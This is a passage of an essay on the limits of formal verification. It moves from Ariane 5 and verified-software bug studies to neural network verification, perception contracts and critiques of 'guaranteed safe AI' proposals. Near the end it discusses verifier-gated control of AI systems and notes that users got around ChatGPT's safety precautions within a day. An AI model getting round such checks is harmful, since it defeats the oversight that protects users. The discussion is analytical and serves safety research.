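That Friday, the Remote Agent team gave the researchers at Ames the Executive's source code and challenged them to find the error using formal methods. The researchers wanted to finish before Monday, when people who knew the answer would return. They split into two groups. One group read the code and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday afternoon it gave those lines to the other group and explained how the code worked, but not where it suspected the error.

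By Sunday morning the second group had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a tool Ames had developed after the 1997 study, translated the model into SPIN's language. SPIN found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

The exercise was only partly blind. The researchers knew that the error was in the Executive and involved communication between a planner process and an Executive process. More importantly, members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997. People found the fault by reading the code, and the model checker confirmed that it was real. Building the model took only about two hours, but the researchers were testing a suspicion rather than searching a whole program. Still, they knew what to look for because model checking had shown them the same mistake two years earlier.

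Deadlock is also easy to check for, because SPIN looks for it by default and nobody has to think of the property. The model doesn't need facts about the spacecraft either, because it lets the processes run in any order. An analyst of the SRI would have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to tell a dangerous overflow from an impossible one. Remote Agent is therefore strong evidence that model checking finds faults in timing and coordination, but it provides little evidence about faults like the one on flight 501.

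### A wrong number on flight VA241

A later Ariane 5 flight went wrong even though its software did what it should. Flight VA241 lifted off from French Guiana on 25 January 2018 with two communications satellites, and within seconds it was heading about 20 degrees away from its planned easterly course. According to Spaceflight Now's *Investigators say erroneous navigation input led Ariane 5 rocket off course* (2018), an inquiry chaired by Toni Tolker-Nielsen, ESA's inspector general, found that the two inertial reference systems were misaligned.

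To align, these units need an azimuth, a compass direction in degrees from north. Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, explained that this mission's special requirements called for 70 degrees. The specification gave 90, the usual value for flights to a geostationary transfer orbit, and the standard quality checks did not catch the error.

The rest of the flight went well. Seradata's *Arianespace knows cause of Ariane 5 flight deviation* notes that the highest and lowest points of the orbit were close to their targets of 45,234 and 249 kilometres. But the tilt of the orbit was wrong, and the satellites had to correct it themselves. SpaceNews reported that one of them, SES-14, would need four weeks more than the planned six months to reach its final orbit.

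Engineers had been using static analysis on Ariane software since the late 1990s, but no proof about the code would have flagged this error. The azimuth is an input, and 70 and 90 are both legal values. An overflow analyser that allows every azimuth from 0 to 360 covers both. A more ambitious proof might establish that for every azimuth a, the unit aligns itself correctly to a:

{the azimuth entered is a} S {the unit is aligned to a}

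This could have been true on VA241, because the units used the value they received. Comparing the two units would not have revealed the error, since both had the same value. A check against earlier flights would have accepted the wrong value, 90, and flagged the correct one, 70.

What could have caught the error is a comparison with a value from a separate source. After flight 501, the Inquiry Board had recommended complete simulations before every mission, as ESA lists under R2. In simplified form, the rocket's heading error is the azimuth entered minus the azimuth required. If the simulation takes the required azimuth from the mission's own trajectory, the error is

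90 − 70 = 20 degrees

and the simulated rocket flies off course. If the simulation takes it from the same faulty specification as the rocket, the error is 90 − 90 = 0, and the simulated flight looks perfect. A simulation is only as independent as its data.

With independent data, the error would have been hard to overlook. The tilt i of an orbit depends on the launch site's latitude and the direction of flight A roughly as

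cos i = cos(latitude) × sin A

The launch site lies about 5 degrees north of the equator. A launch due east (A = 90) gives an orbit tilted about 5 degrees to the equator, while one 20 degrees further south (A = 110) gives a tilt of about 21 degrees. These figures ignore later manoeuvres, but a difference that large would still be obvious to anyone who compared the simulated orbit with the one the customers ordered.

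In terms of the six conditions, a suitable method existed, and engineers could have applied it to the right unit and read every warning, but it would have produced none. The error was in a fact about the mission, and the software could not detect that it was false. Arianespace said the inquiry had highlighted the need for more robust control of certain data. ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) reports that the inquiry presented its recommendations to the heads of the programme on 28 February, about five weeks after the flight.

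### What goes wrong in verified software

Remote Agent and VA241 are single cases. Studies of verified programs provide counts, although they address the slightly different question of which faults remain after verification.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that store copies of data on several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof that it correctly implemented its protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

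| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 11 | 2 | 3 | 16 |

The "connecting code", or shim layer, links the verified program to the operating system's network and disk functions. None of the bugs were in the protocols, although the team looked specifically for protocol bugs and searched for more than eight months. Comparable systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so this is good evidence that a proof removes the faults it covers.

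Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment it ran in. Verdi's server, for example, was written as if a single call to the network would always deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. In another case, if one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack space and crashed the server helping it catch up. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it used.

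The specification bugs were harder to see because nothing crashed. Applications generally expect a system like IronFleet to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. Two of the bugs in the tools were more worrying in principle, since they could make the verifier accept incorrect programs.

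The environment assumption failed most often in practice, but many of these assumptions were easier to test than Ariane's trajectory, because the behaviour of networks and disks is documented and the same for everyone. The researchers built a toolkit that tests the specifications, tools and connecting code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. That figure probably overstates how well the toolkit would find new bugs, because they designed it after finding these 16. They studied only three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in commercial software.

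*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, such as a wrong constant in a decompression step. Unverified code accounts for about 69% of the vulnerabilities, the same as the connecting code's share in the 2017 study.

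Kobeissi is not a neutral observer, because his company, Symbolic Software (2026), was in a public dispute with Cryspen, which develops libcrux. Cryspen had said that no one had found bugs in the verified code, and Symbolic Software responded by reporting three. But Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* also acknowledges that the proofs do not cover all of libcrux and that users have to trust the compilers and the verification framework. Both sides therefore agree that the verification has limits, but disagree about whether users understood where those limits were.

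Some results are more favourable to verification. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes 105 million test runs with varied inputs on a verified compression program written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they did expose one in Lean's runtime system and a separate fault in an unverified file reader. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that verification uncovered missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation, but no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library. The researchers credit the library's existing tests for this. Where other checks are already good, verification provides assurance but prevents fewer failures than its advocates might expect.

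A correct proof can also rest on a wrong specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several sizes. The specification always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proof succeeded and the tests for that size passed, but tests with known answers for the larger sizes exposed the error. This closely resembles flight 501, where an assumption that held for Ariane 4 did not hold for Ariane 5.

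Such defects are fairly common. *Vero* (2026), which provides 43 program collections for testing automatic provers, reports 38 confirmed specification defects in 9 of them. The curators found the defects by trying to prove specifications false or impossible to satisfy. This check would not have caught the error in FrodoKEM's specification, which could be satisfied but described the wrong thing. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 faulty specifications in another collection, including one that requires a program to decrypt a text when it should encrypt it.

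Sometimes the verification tool itself fails. In July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, and an independent checker accepted it. Three days later a researcher traced the error to a bug in the kernel. Such failures seem to be rare. People noticed this one quickly because the result was so surprising, but a false proof that a conversion never overflows would attract much less attention.

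### Eighty-nine defects put back

None of these studies measures how often verification finds a fault that is actually there. Measuring that requires faults that the researchers know about and the people doing the verification do not. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) set up such an experiment. They chose 89 memory-safety defects, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch, from four operating systems for small devices. All 89 came from a public database of vulnerabilities, so they had escaped the developers' own checks. One researcher put the defects back into the code, and others wrote the proofs knowing only which functions to verify.

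The proofs used bounded model checking, with a limit on how many times each loop could run, and detected 66 (74%) of the 89 defects. They detected another 8 once the researchers let loops run longer, allowed longer strings or included another source file. The remaining 15 went undetected, 10 of them because the checker ran out of memory. The proofs also exposed 19 previously unknown defects. The last 21 proofs, written when the researchers already had experience, took a median of 72 minutes each to write.

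This is the best available estimate of how often the method succeeds when applied to the right code. The experiment gave the proof writers the right component, as the clean-room weekend had partly done, and they knew that every function they received contained a defect, which may have made them more persistent. If a project verified only half of its functions, and the defects were spread evenly, the detection rate would fall from 74% to 37%. Memory safety also favours the method, because it is the same property for every program and needs no specification from the customer.

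To write the proofs, the researchers began with no assumptions about a function's inputs and added only those needed to remove each error report. They then checked whether the rest of the program could violate each assumption, and reported a defect if it could. Nobody made this check for BH. The researchers had no tool for this step, so they relied on experience and intuition to decide which assumptions looked doubtful.

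The researchers also examined eight older proofs by engineers of FreeRTOS, one of the systems. In one proof, a wrong assumption fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value. The function therefore rejected every packet early, so the checker examined only about 11% of its code and could not find errors in the rest. Another proof reached less than 6%. Amusuo and colleagues point out that a simple coverage report, which shows the lines the checker reached, would have revealed the mistake.

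A coverage report would not have helped with BH. With values in the Ariane 4 range, the program still reaches the conversion on every pass, so the report would have marked the line as covered.

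## What plays the part of the Ariane trajectory when a learned component is verified?

Programmers wrote the software in the earlier cases line by line, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. The most common kind is the neural network, a long chain of simple calculations governed by thousands or millions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples, such as photographs of a road labelled with the distance to the car ahead. No engineer writes down how the network should work out the distance from a photograph, so a verifier has no specification to check it against.

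Researchers usually prove a property of this form instead:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y

Here f is the network, X corresponds to the precondition p in {p} S {q}, and Y corresponds to the postcondition q. A proof about a network depends on X just as a proof about the conversion of BH depends on the range of velocities, but X can be much harder to choose and to compare with the real world.

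### How a proof about a network works

Many networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. A toy network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the methods:

```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
output = a + b
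```

Let X be the range from −1 to 1, and let Y be all numbers up to 1.5. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 and the property is true.

An analyser that uses plain intervals finds that a and b each lie in [0, 1], adds the upper ends and gets 2. It cannot prove the property, because intervals do not record that a and b are never positive together. The leading tools use linear bound propagation, which carries straight-line bounds through the network. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves 1, which proves the property.

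If the straight lines are not tight enough, the tool divides X into parts and treats each part separately, a method called branch and bound. For x between −1 and 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, a is at most 1 and b is 0. After this split, even plain intervals give a bound of 1.

Another approach passes the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Each ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its sum along. Once the solver has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a linear formula. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. The problem is NP-complete (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*), so no known method solves every large case quickly.

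### From ACAS Xu to 138 million parameters

Much of this research began with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers proposed replacing its large lookup table with much smaller neural networks. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that these networks had unsafe regions that the table did not, which is why they needed checking. It also describes Reluplex, a solver-based tool that proved properties of the networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each.

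The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test problem in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. There are 45 networks with 300 neurons each (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each network takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns a score for each of five possible advisories. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed each tool less than two minutes per problem.

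*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The largest network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, so such tools are beginning to take less work to build.

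These numbers make the field look more mature than it is. The largest network appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel of an image to change. A minimal tool that its developer entered as a baseline settled 1,551 problems, almost half as many as the winner, so a good part of the set is easy.

The tools also make mistakes. The fourth-placed one gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Such mistakes are difficult to detect because nobody knows the right answer to many hard problems. One set of problems therefore contains only false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, and a tool that reports a proof for any of them probably has a bug.

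### The network on paper and the network in the machine

A proof may also be about a slightly different network from the one that runs, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to find inputs for which a complete verifier, one designed to settle every question it receives, made false claims about a trained network. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that these failures occurred around synthetic inputs, and reports others around unaltered test images, within the region that a verifier had certified.

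A verifier that allows for rounding in its own calculations does not fully solve the problem, because the result also depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Parallel hardware can change this order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the mathematical network but unsound for the deployed one, and show that the difference can be arbitrarily large in specially constructed networks.

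The competition ran into a mild form of this in 2025, when the same counterexample violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed one reference environment for checking counterexamples. If the network's output in that environment missed the violation by a tiny margin, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results reproducible but leaves borderline cases ambiguous.

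This gap concerns an assumption about the computer, which engineers choose, so they can do a lot about it. They can prove a slightly stronger property than they need, which covers ordinary rounding, or use fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known bound. They have much less control over the scenes in front of a camera.

### Following the whole vehicle through time

A correct output at one moment does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe, because each command changes the situation that the network faces next. Closed-loop verification therefore follows the network, the controller and the vehicle together:

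1. Start with a set that contains every state in which the vehicle may begin.
2. Compute bounds on the network's commands for all of these states.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the vehicle can reach before the next command.
4. Repeat from this new set until the time is up, and check that none of the sets touches the forbidden region.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for this task, which includes a cruise-control problem. A car drives at about 30 metres per second behind another car, which suddenly slows down. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at the initial speed. The network gives a new command every 0.1 seconds, so a proof for 5 seconds must cover 50 commands. The tool CORA completed the proof in about 3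 seconds.

Each round adds some impossible states to the set, and the excess can grow until the proof fails. This happened to CORA on a spacecraft-docking problem, although simulated runs looked stable. On a cart-pole balancing problem, CORA succeeded only after its team cut the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original size, which left about 2.6% (0.4⁴) of the original set of starting states.

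Closed-loop proofs also need assumptions about how people will act. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a short list. In one problem, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder, descending towards it at 22.5 feet per second, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA proved this for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, and found a violation for a pilot who always chooses the worst one. The networks and starting position were the same in both cases, so the results differed because of the assumption about the pilot.

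Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, note that most work on ACAS Xu had examined the networks alone and not whether the aircraft avoid each other. Their closed-loop analysis assumed perfect sensors, pilots who follow advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight. It found the networks unsafe even under these favorable conditions, so more realistic ones would probably not make them safe. If it had found them safe, the same assumptions would have been a serious weakness, because real conditions could be worse.

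### What X contains when the input is a picture

In all these closed-loop problems, the network receives the vehicle's state as a few exact numbers. The cruise-control network, for example, gets the true distance to the car ahead, which a real car can only estimate. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) explains that researchers rarely include a camera because images contain too many values and no mathematical model gives the image for each state of the vehicle. It searches for failures in simulation instead.

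When researchers do verify a network that takes images, they have to define X in some other way. Kaulen and colleagues describe several versions:

| Problem | What X contains |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ranges for five numbers that describe the aircraft's state |
| Small image classifiers | Chosen photographs, with each colour value changed by at most 1 part in 255 |
| Indoor robot camera | Views from a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre |
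| Distance to the car ahead | Images that a second network generates from a distance and four further numbers, all within small ranges |

Only the first version resembles a trajectory, because an engineer can compare a range of speeds with the speeds that aircraft actually fly. The second version covers tiny changes to whichever photographs somebody chose. If fog replaces half the light from a dark car with white, a pixel with a brightness of 40 out of 255 becomes about 148. The proof allows brightness to change by only one step, and this change is more than 100.

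The last version is the most ambitious, because the generator takes the place of the missing camera model. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the given ranges. But the generator is itself a trained network, and if its training images contained no fog, there is no reason to expect any choice of the four numbers to produce it. The four numbers also have no agreed meaning outside the generator, so no weather report could show whether today's road lies within their ranges. Engineers could have translated the limit on BH into a limit on velocity, but nobody has a comparable way to translate these numbers into weather.

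Leaving X open does not help either, although on Ariane an open range would at least have produced an alarm about BH. For a camera, an open X includes every possible pattern of pixels, and most of these show nothing and have no correct distance. Every network would fail, so the alarm would carry no information.

### A braking car in fog

A simple calculation shows how a valid proof and a crash can go together. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and the car brakes when the estimate falls to a fixed threshold. After a delay of 0.5 seconds, it slows down by 8 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

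20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 8) = 10 + 25 = 35 metres

Suppose engineers have established, for their set X, that the network overestimates the distance by at most 2 metres. They set the threshold to 37 metres. The true distance is then at least 35 metres when braking begins, so the car provably stops in time.

In fog, the network overestimates by 12 metres. When it reports 37 metres, the obstacle is 25 metres away. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and has 15 left for braking, so its speed v at the obstacle satisfies

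v² = 20² − 2 × 8 × 15 = 160

and the car hits at about 12.6 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour. The proof still stands, because it covers only errors of up to 2 metres.

For an overestimate of e metres, where e lies between 2 and 27, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 4 × √(e − 2) metres per second. An overestimate of 3 metres, one metre beyond the assumption, causes a collision at 4 metres per second. No operation in the software fails, because the network's output in fog is an ordinary number. On flight 501, the conversion at least raised an error when BH left its range.

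### Contracts on the camera's error

Astorga and colleagues proposed the perception contract as a remedy in 2023. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it for a perception module h, which maps the true state x and the surroundings e to a perceived value. The contract M assigns each true state a set of possible perceived values, and h(x, e) must lie in M(x) for all surroundings e in a stated set E′. The contract also refers to a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves under its controller.

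For the car, M would assign to a true distance d every reading up to d + 2, and E′ would be clear weather. The engineers can then prove the braking rule safe from M alone, without analysing millions of parameters. They can also use the contract backwards, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* does, to find the true states that could have produced a reading. A reading of 37 metres means a true distance of at least 35. Researchers have built such contracts for lane-keeping cars and for aircraft that land by camera. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies the aircraft case.

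Unlike a set of pixels, M is stated in metres, so testers can refute it without any knowledge of the network. One photograph taken in fog at a measured distance of 37 metres, with a reading of 49, is enough. The contract also states E′ as an explicit condition, much like the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract, so anyone planning to sell the car in a foggy region can compare that region with E′.

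However, the developers build M from data, so it may be wrong even within E′ if their sample missed an unusual scene. Also, the limit on BH was a number, but "clear weather" is a verbal description, so two engineers may disagree about whether light mist belongs to E′, and no calculation can settle the disagreement.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) starts instead from the rest of the system, and uses a technique from ordinary software verification to derive what that part needs to assume about the learned component. For the car, this can be done without the network. If the threshold is T metres, the car is safe exactly when the overestimate at the moment of braking is at most T − 35. With T = 37, the camera may overestimate by 2 metres. To tolerate 12 metres, the engineers would have to raise T to 47, and the car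 would then brake 10 metres earlier for every obstacle, even in sunshine.

This method finds how good the camera has to be, but someone still has to measure how good it is. Ariane's flight engineers, by contrast, already had the trajectory figures to compare with a derived limit.

### Statistical bounds and the data behind them

Engineers can measure the error by photographing obstacles at known distances and recording each overestimate. Suppose they do this 999 times and the next photograph comes from the same conditions, so that each of the 1,000 errors is equally likely to be the largest. The next error then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest, so there is at least a 99.9% chance that it won't exceed the largest recorded error. This is the simplest form of conformal prediction, and it works for a network of any size. Ladner and colleagues list two competing tools that use the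 approach, NNV and n2v. NNV's developers say the approach works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

A good sample will probably include fog even if nobody thought of it. If 1% of driving is in fog and the engineers sample at random, the chance that 999 photographs include no fog is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.004%. The largest recorded error would be about 12 metres, and the engineers would choose a threshold of 47. But if fog appears in only one photograph in a thousand, the chance of missing it rises to about 37%.

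A bound of this kind also holds only on average over all conditions. An error bound of 2 metres that holds for 99.9% of photographs may fail on every foggy one, if fog is rare enough. The 99.9% is also a rate per photograph, so if a car brakes for obstacles 10,000 times, its error could exceed the bound about ten times.

The condition about the next photograph matters most, because engineers cannot confirm it from the data. Measurements of BH from many Ariane 4 flights would have supported a good statistical bound for the next Ariane 4 flight but would have had no bearing on Ariane 5. A new camera, a new country or another round of training can likewise make the car's old data inapplicable. Somebody has to notice when this happens, and engineers then have to collect new data.

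### Monitors that test the assumption on the road

A run-time monitor checks the assumption while the vehicle is operating. The simplest monitor for the car uses its speed. At 20 metres per second, the distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by 2 metres every tenth of a second, and the monitor raises an alarm if the network's estimates do not. This catches a network whose estimates jump around. It misses the error caused by fog in the example, because an estimate that is always 12 metres too high also falls by 2 metres every tenth of a second.

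A second camera with the same network would probably make a similar error in the same fog, just as the back-up SRI failed for the same reason as the active one. A radar is more useful because it measures distance differently. If the radar is accurate to within 1 metre and the camera to within 2 metres in clear weather, their readings should never differ by more than 3 metres in those conditions. In the fog they differ by at least 11 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm.

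With the monitor, the engineers can prove that the car stops in time without assuming anything about the camera, provided they raise the threshold from 37 metres to 39. As long as there is no alarm, the camera's reading is at most 3 metres above the radar's, which is at most 1 metre above the true distance. The camera therefore overestimates by at most 4 metres, whatever the weather. The engineers still have to assume that the radar is accurate, but that may be easier to justify, because the radar's accuracy does not depend on how a scene looks.

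The alarm also has to come early enough. If the radar detects the obstacle only at 30 metres, the car, which needs 35 metres to stop, hits it at about 8.9 metres per second. This is slower than 12.6 but still falls short of the proved guarantee. An alarm limit of 3 metres also causes false alarms if the radar is sometimes less accurate than the engineers believed, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. A higher limit reduces false alarms, but the braking threshold then has to rise by the same amount.

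Another kind of monitor raises an alarm when the image looks unlike the training images. It needs no second sensor and could detect fog long before an obstacle appears. But such a detector is usually a learned component too, so the question of which images it handles correctly comes up again.

Finally, engineers have to decide what the vehicle does after an alarm. The SRIs detected the BH overflow at once, but they responded by shutting down, which led to the loss of the rocket. A car can usually slow down when its camera is no longer reliable. A rocket 37 seconds into flight cannot stop, so its designers need a response that keeps it flying, and they have to check that response under the conditions that set off the alarm.

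## Do proposals for provably safe AI answer the requirements objection?

Some researchers want to combine a proof under stated assumptions, a monitor that tests those assumptions and a fallback for when they fail, and apply the combination to AI systems far more capable than a network that estimates distances. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in such systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, for example, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their alternative has three components:

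- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

In this design, the AI system can affect the world only through proposals that the verifier has approved.

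### Where the Ariane 5 trajectory would go

The three components fit the formula W, S ⊢ R, in which facts about the world (W) and a specification (S) together imply the requirement (R). The world model is W. The safety specification, despite its name, is R, because it describes effects in the world. The AI system's behaviour, or the plan it proposes, takes the place of S, and the verifier establishes the implication.

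Le Lann's objection concerned proofs that use neither W nor R, but this verifier requires both. The Ariane team would have had to put a trajectory into the world model. The verifier would have rejected the SRI with Ariane 5's trajectory and approved it with Ariane 4's. The outcome would therefore have depended on the trajectory in the world model, as it depended on the trajectory data on flight 501, and the verifier cannot check whether the rocket will fly that trajectory.

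Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used program-testing tool Hypothesis, makes this criticism in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He tells the advocates that they still have the same problem and have "just moved it around a bit", because they must convince him that the world model matches the real world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

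Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit." This is a good answer to the charge that their approach is worse than others, but stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be true. Flight 501 suggests that explicit assumptions still have some value, because other people can check them.

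### Allowing for uncertainty

The advocates expect the model to be inexact. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to represent two kinds of uncertainty: Bayesian uncertainty, which can be expressed as probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody has a basis for assigning probabilities. For Knightian uncertainty, the model gives a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check that the specification holds for all of them.

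Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, explains the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model may state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, without predicting its value. A guarantee needs this statement to be true, but not precise. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, which means it allows everything that can happen and some things that cannot.

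An overapproximation is sound only if it covers the vehicle that actually flies. In the toy program from earlier, suppose a cautious engineer doubles the Ariane 4 maximum for the input v from 30 to 60. The verifier approves the program, because 60 is below the safe limit of about 81.9. If the engineer triples the maximum to 90 instead, the verifier rejects the program. Neither range contains Ariane 5's 150, and nothing in the Ariane 4 data shows how large the margin must be. The engineer has to find that out from somebody who knows the vehicle that will fly.

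Dalrymple and colleagues also let the guarantee weaken with doubts about the model. Suppose a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 400 steps and an ε of 0.0001, this gives about 96%. But somebody has to choose ε, and engineers who trusted a trajectory because Ariane 4 had flown it for years would probably have chosen a very small value, so the formula would have given a reassuring result.

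Their next safeguard is human audit. They rank world models from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, and at level 3 human experts have fully audited the model. At level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so it needs no model. An overflow analysis of the SRI that allowed any range of values would be at level 5, and one that used a trajectory Ariane 5's flight engineers had checked would be at level 3. The project actually relied on "a large margin of safety", an argument close to level 0.

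An audit would have helped on Ariane only if the auditors had the new flight data. Several partners had already agreed to the decision about BH and to leaving the trajectory out, so an audit by the same people might also have approved the model. But it would at least have given them a specific figure to examine.

People are harder to model than rockets. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing the possible behaviours and checking them all. This works when the list is short, as it was for the pilot who chose among a few accelerations. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. A model that allows every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer is no more useful than an open range was for a camera's images. It includes somebody who does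 harm after reading almost any answer, so the verifier would reject nearly everything.

### Narrow guarantees and broad ones

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose starting with narrow applications, such as a computer that provably prevents logins without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They and their critics disagree mainly about how far such guarantees extend.

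Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. JPL used a verification tool on the lander's software, which provided a guarantee against flaws inside the program but none about the landing. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software verification would reduce the risk of failure from 50% to 40%.

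Dickson also thinks that advocates promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that this misrepresents the proposal, because the specification may contain probabilities of harm. The 2024 paper supports that reply, since it accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure as a guarantee. But a probability calculated within a world model is only as reliable as the model, so the reply answers the point about 0% and does not answer Dickson's main objection.

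On DNA, Dickson argues more specifically that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much easier task, which is to check narrower questions.

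The 2024 paper offers support for both sides. The synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens needs only a list of forbidden sequences and a proof that the machine checks every order against it. However, one of the paper's worked examples is an AI system that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a limit. Its world model is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology." The list makes the proof feasible because it shrinks the requirement from "makes nothing harmful" to "makes nothing on this list". A harmful sequence missing from the list would pass even though the proof was correct, so buyers need to know which requirement the certificate covers.

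Stephen Omohundro, another co-author, gave a different answer in the comments on Dickson's essay. He wrote that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems because they can design systems whose safety is provable. This is the best reply available for flight 501. If the code had capped BH, an analyser could have proved the conversion safe for every trajectory, and engineers could have removed the assumption instead of documenting it. The method is limited because the value is wrong whenever the cap takes effect, which would have been harmless for BH but not for the rocket's attitude.

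Another participant in that discussion pointed to requirements that the component's design alone cannot settle. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But stating that it never sends a harmless-looking sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require describing every other system the program might reach. Omohundro described a more limited aim of protecting infrastructure against specified classes of attacker.

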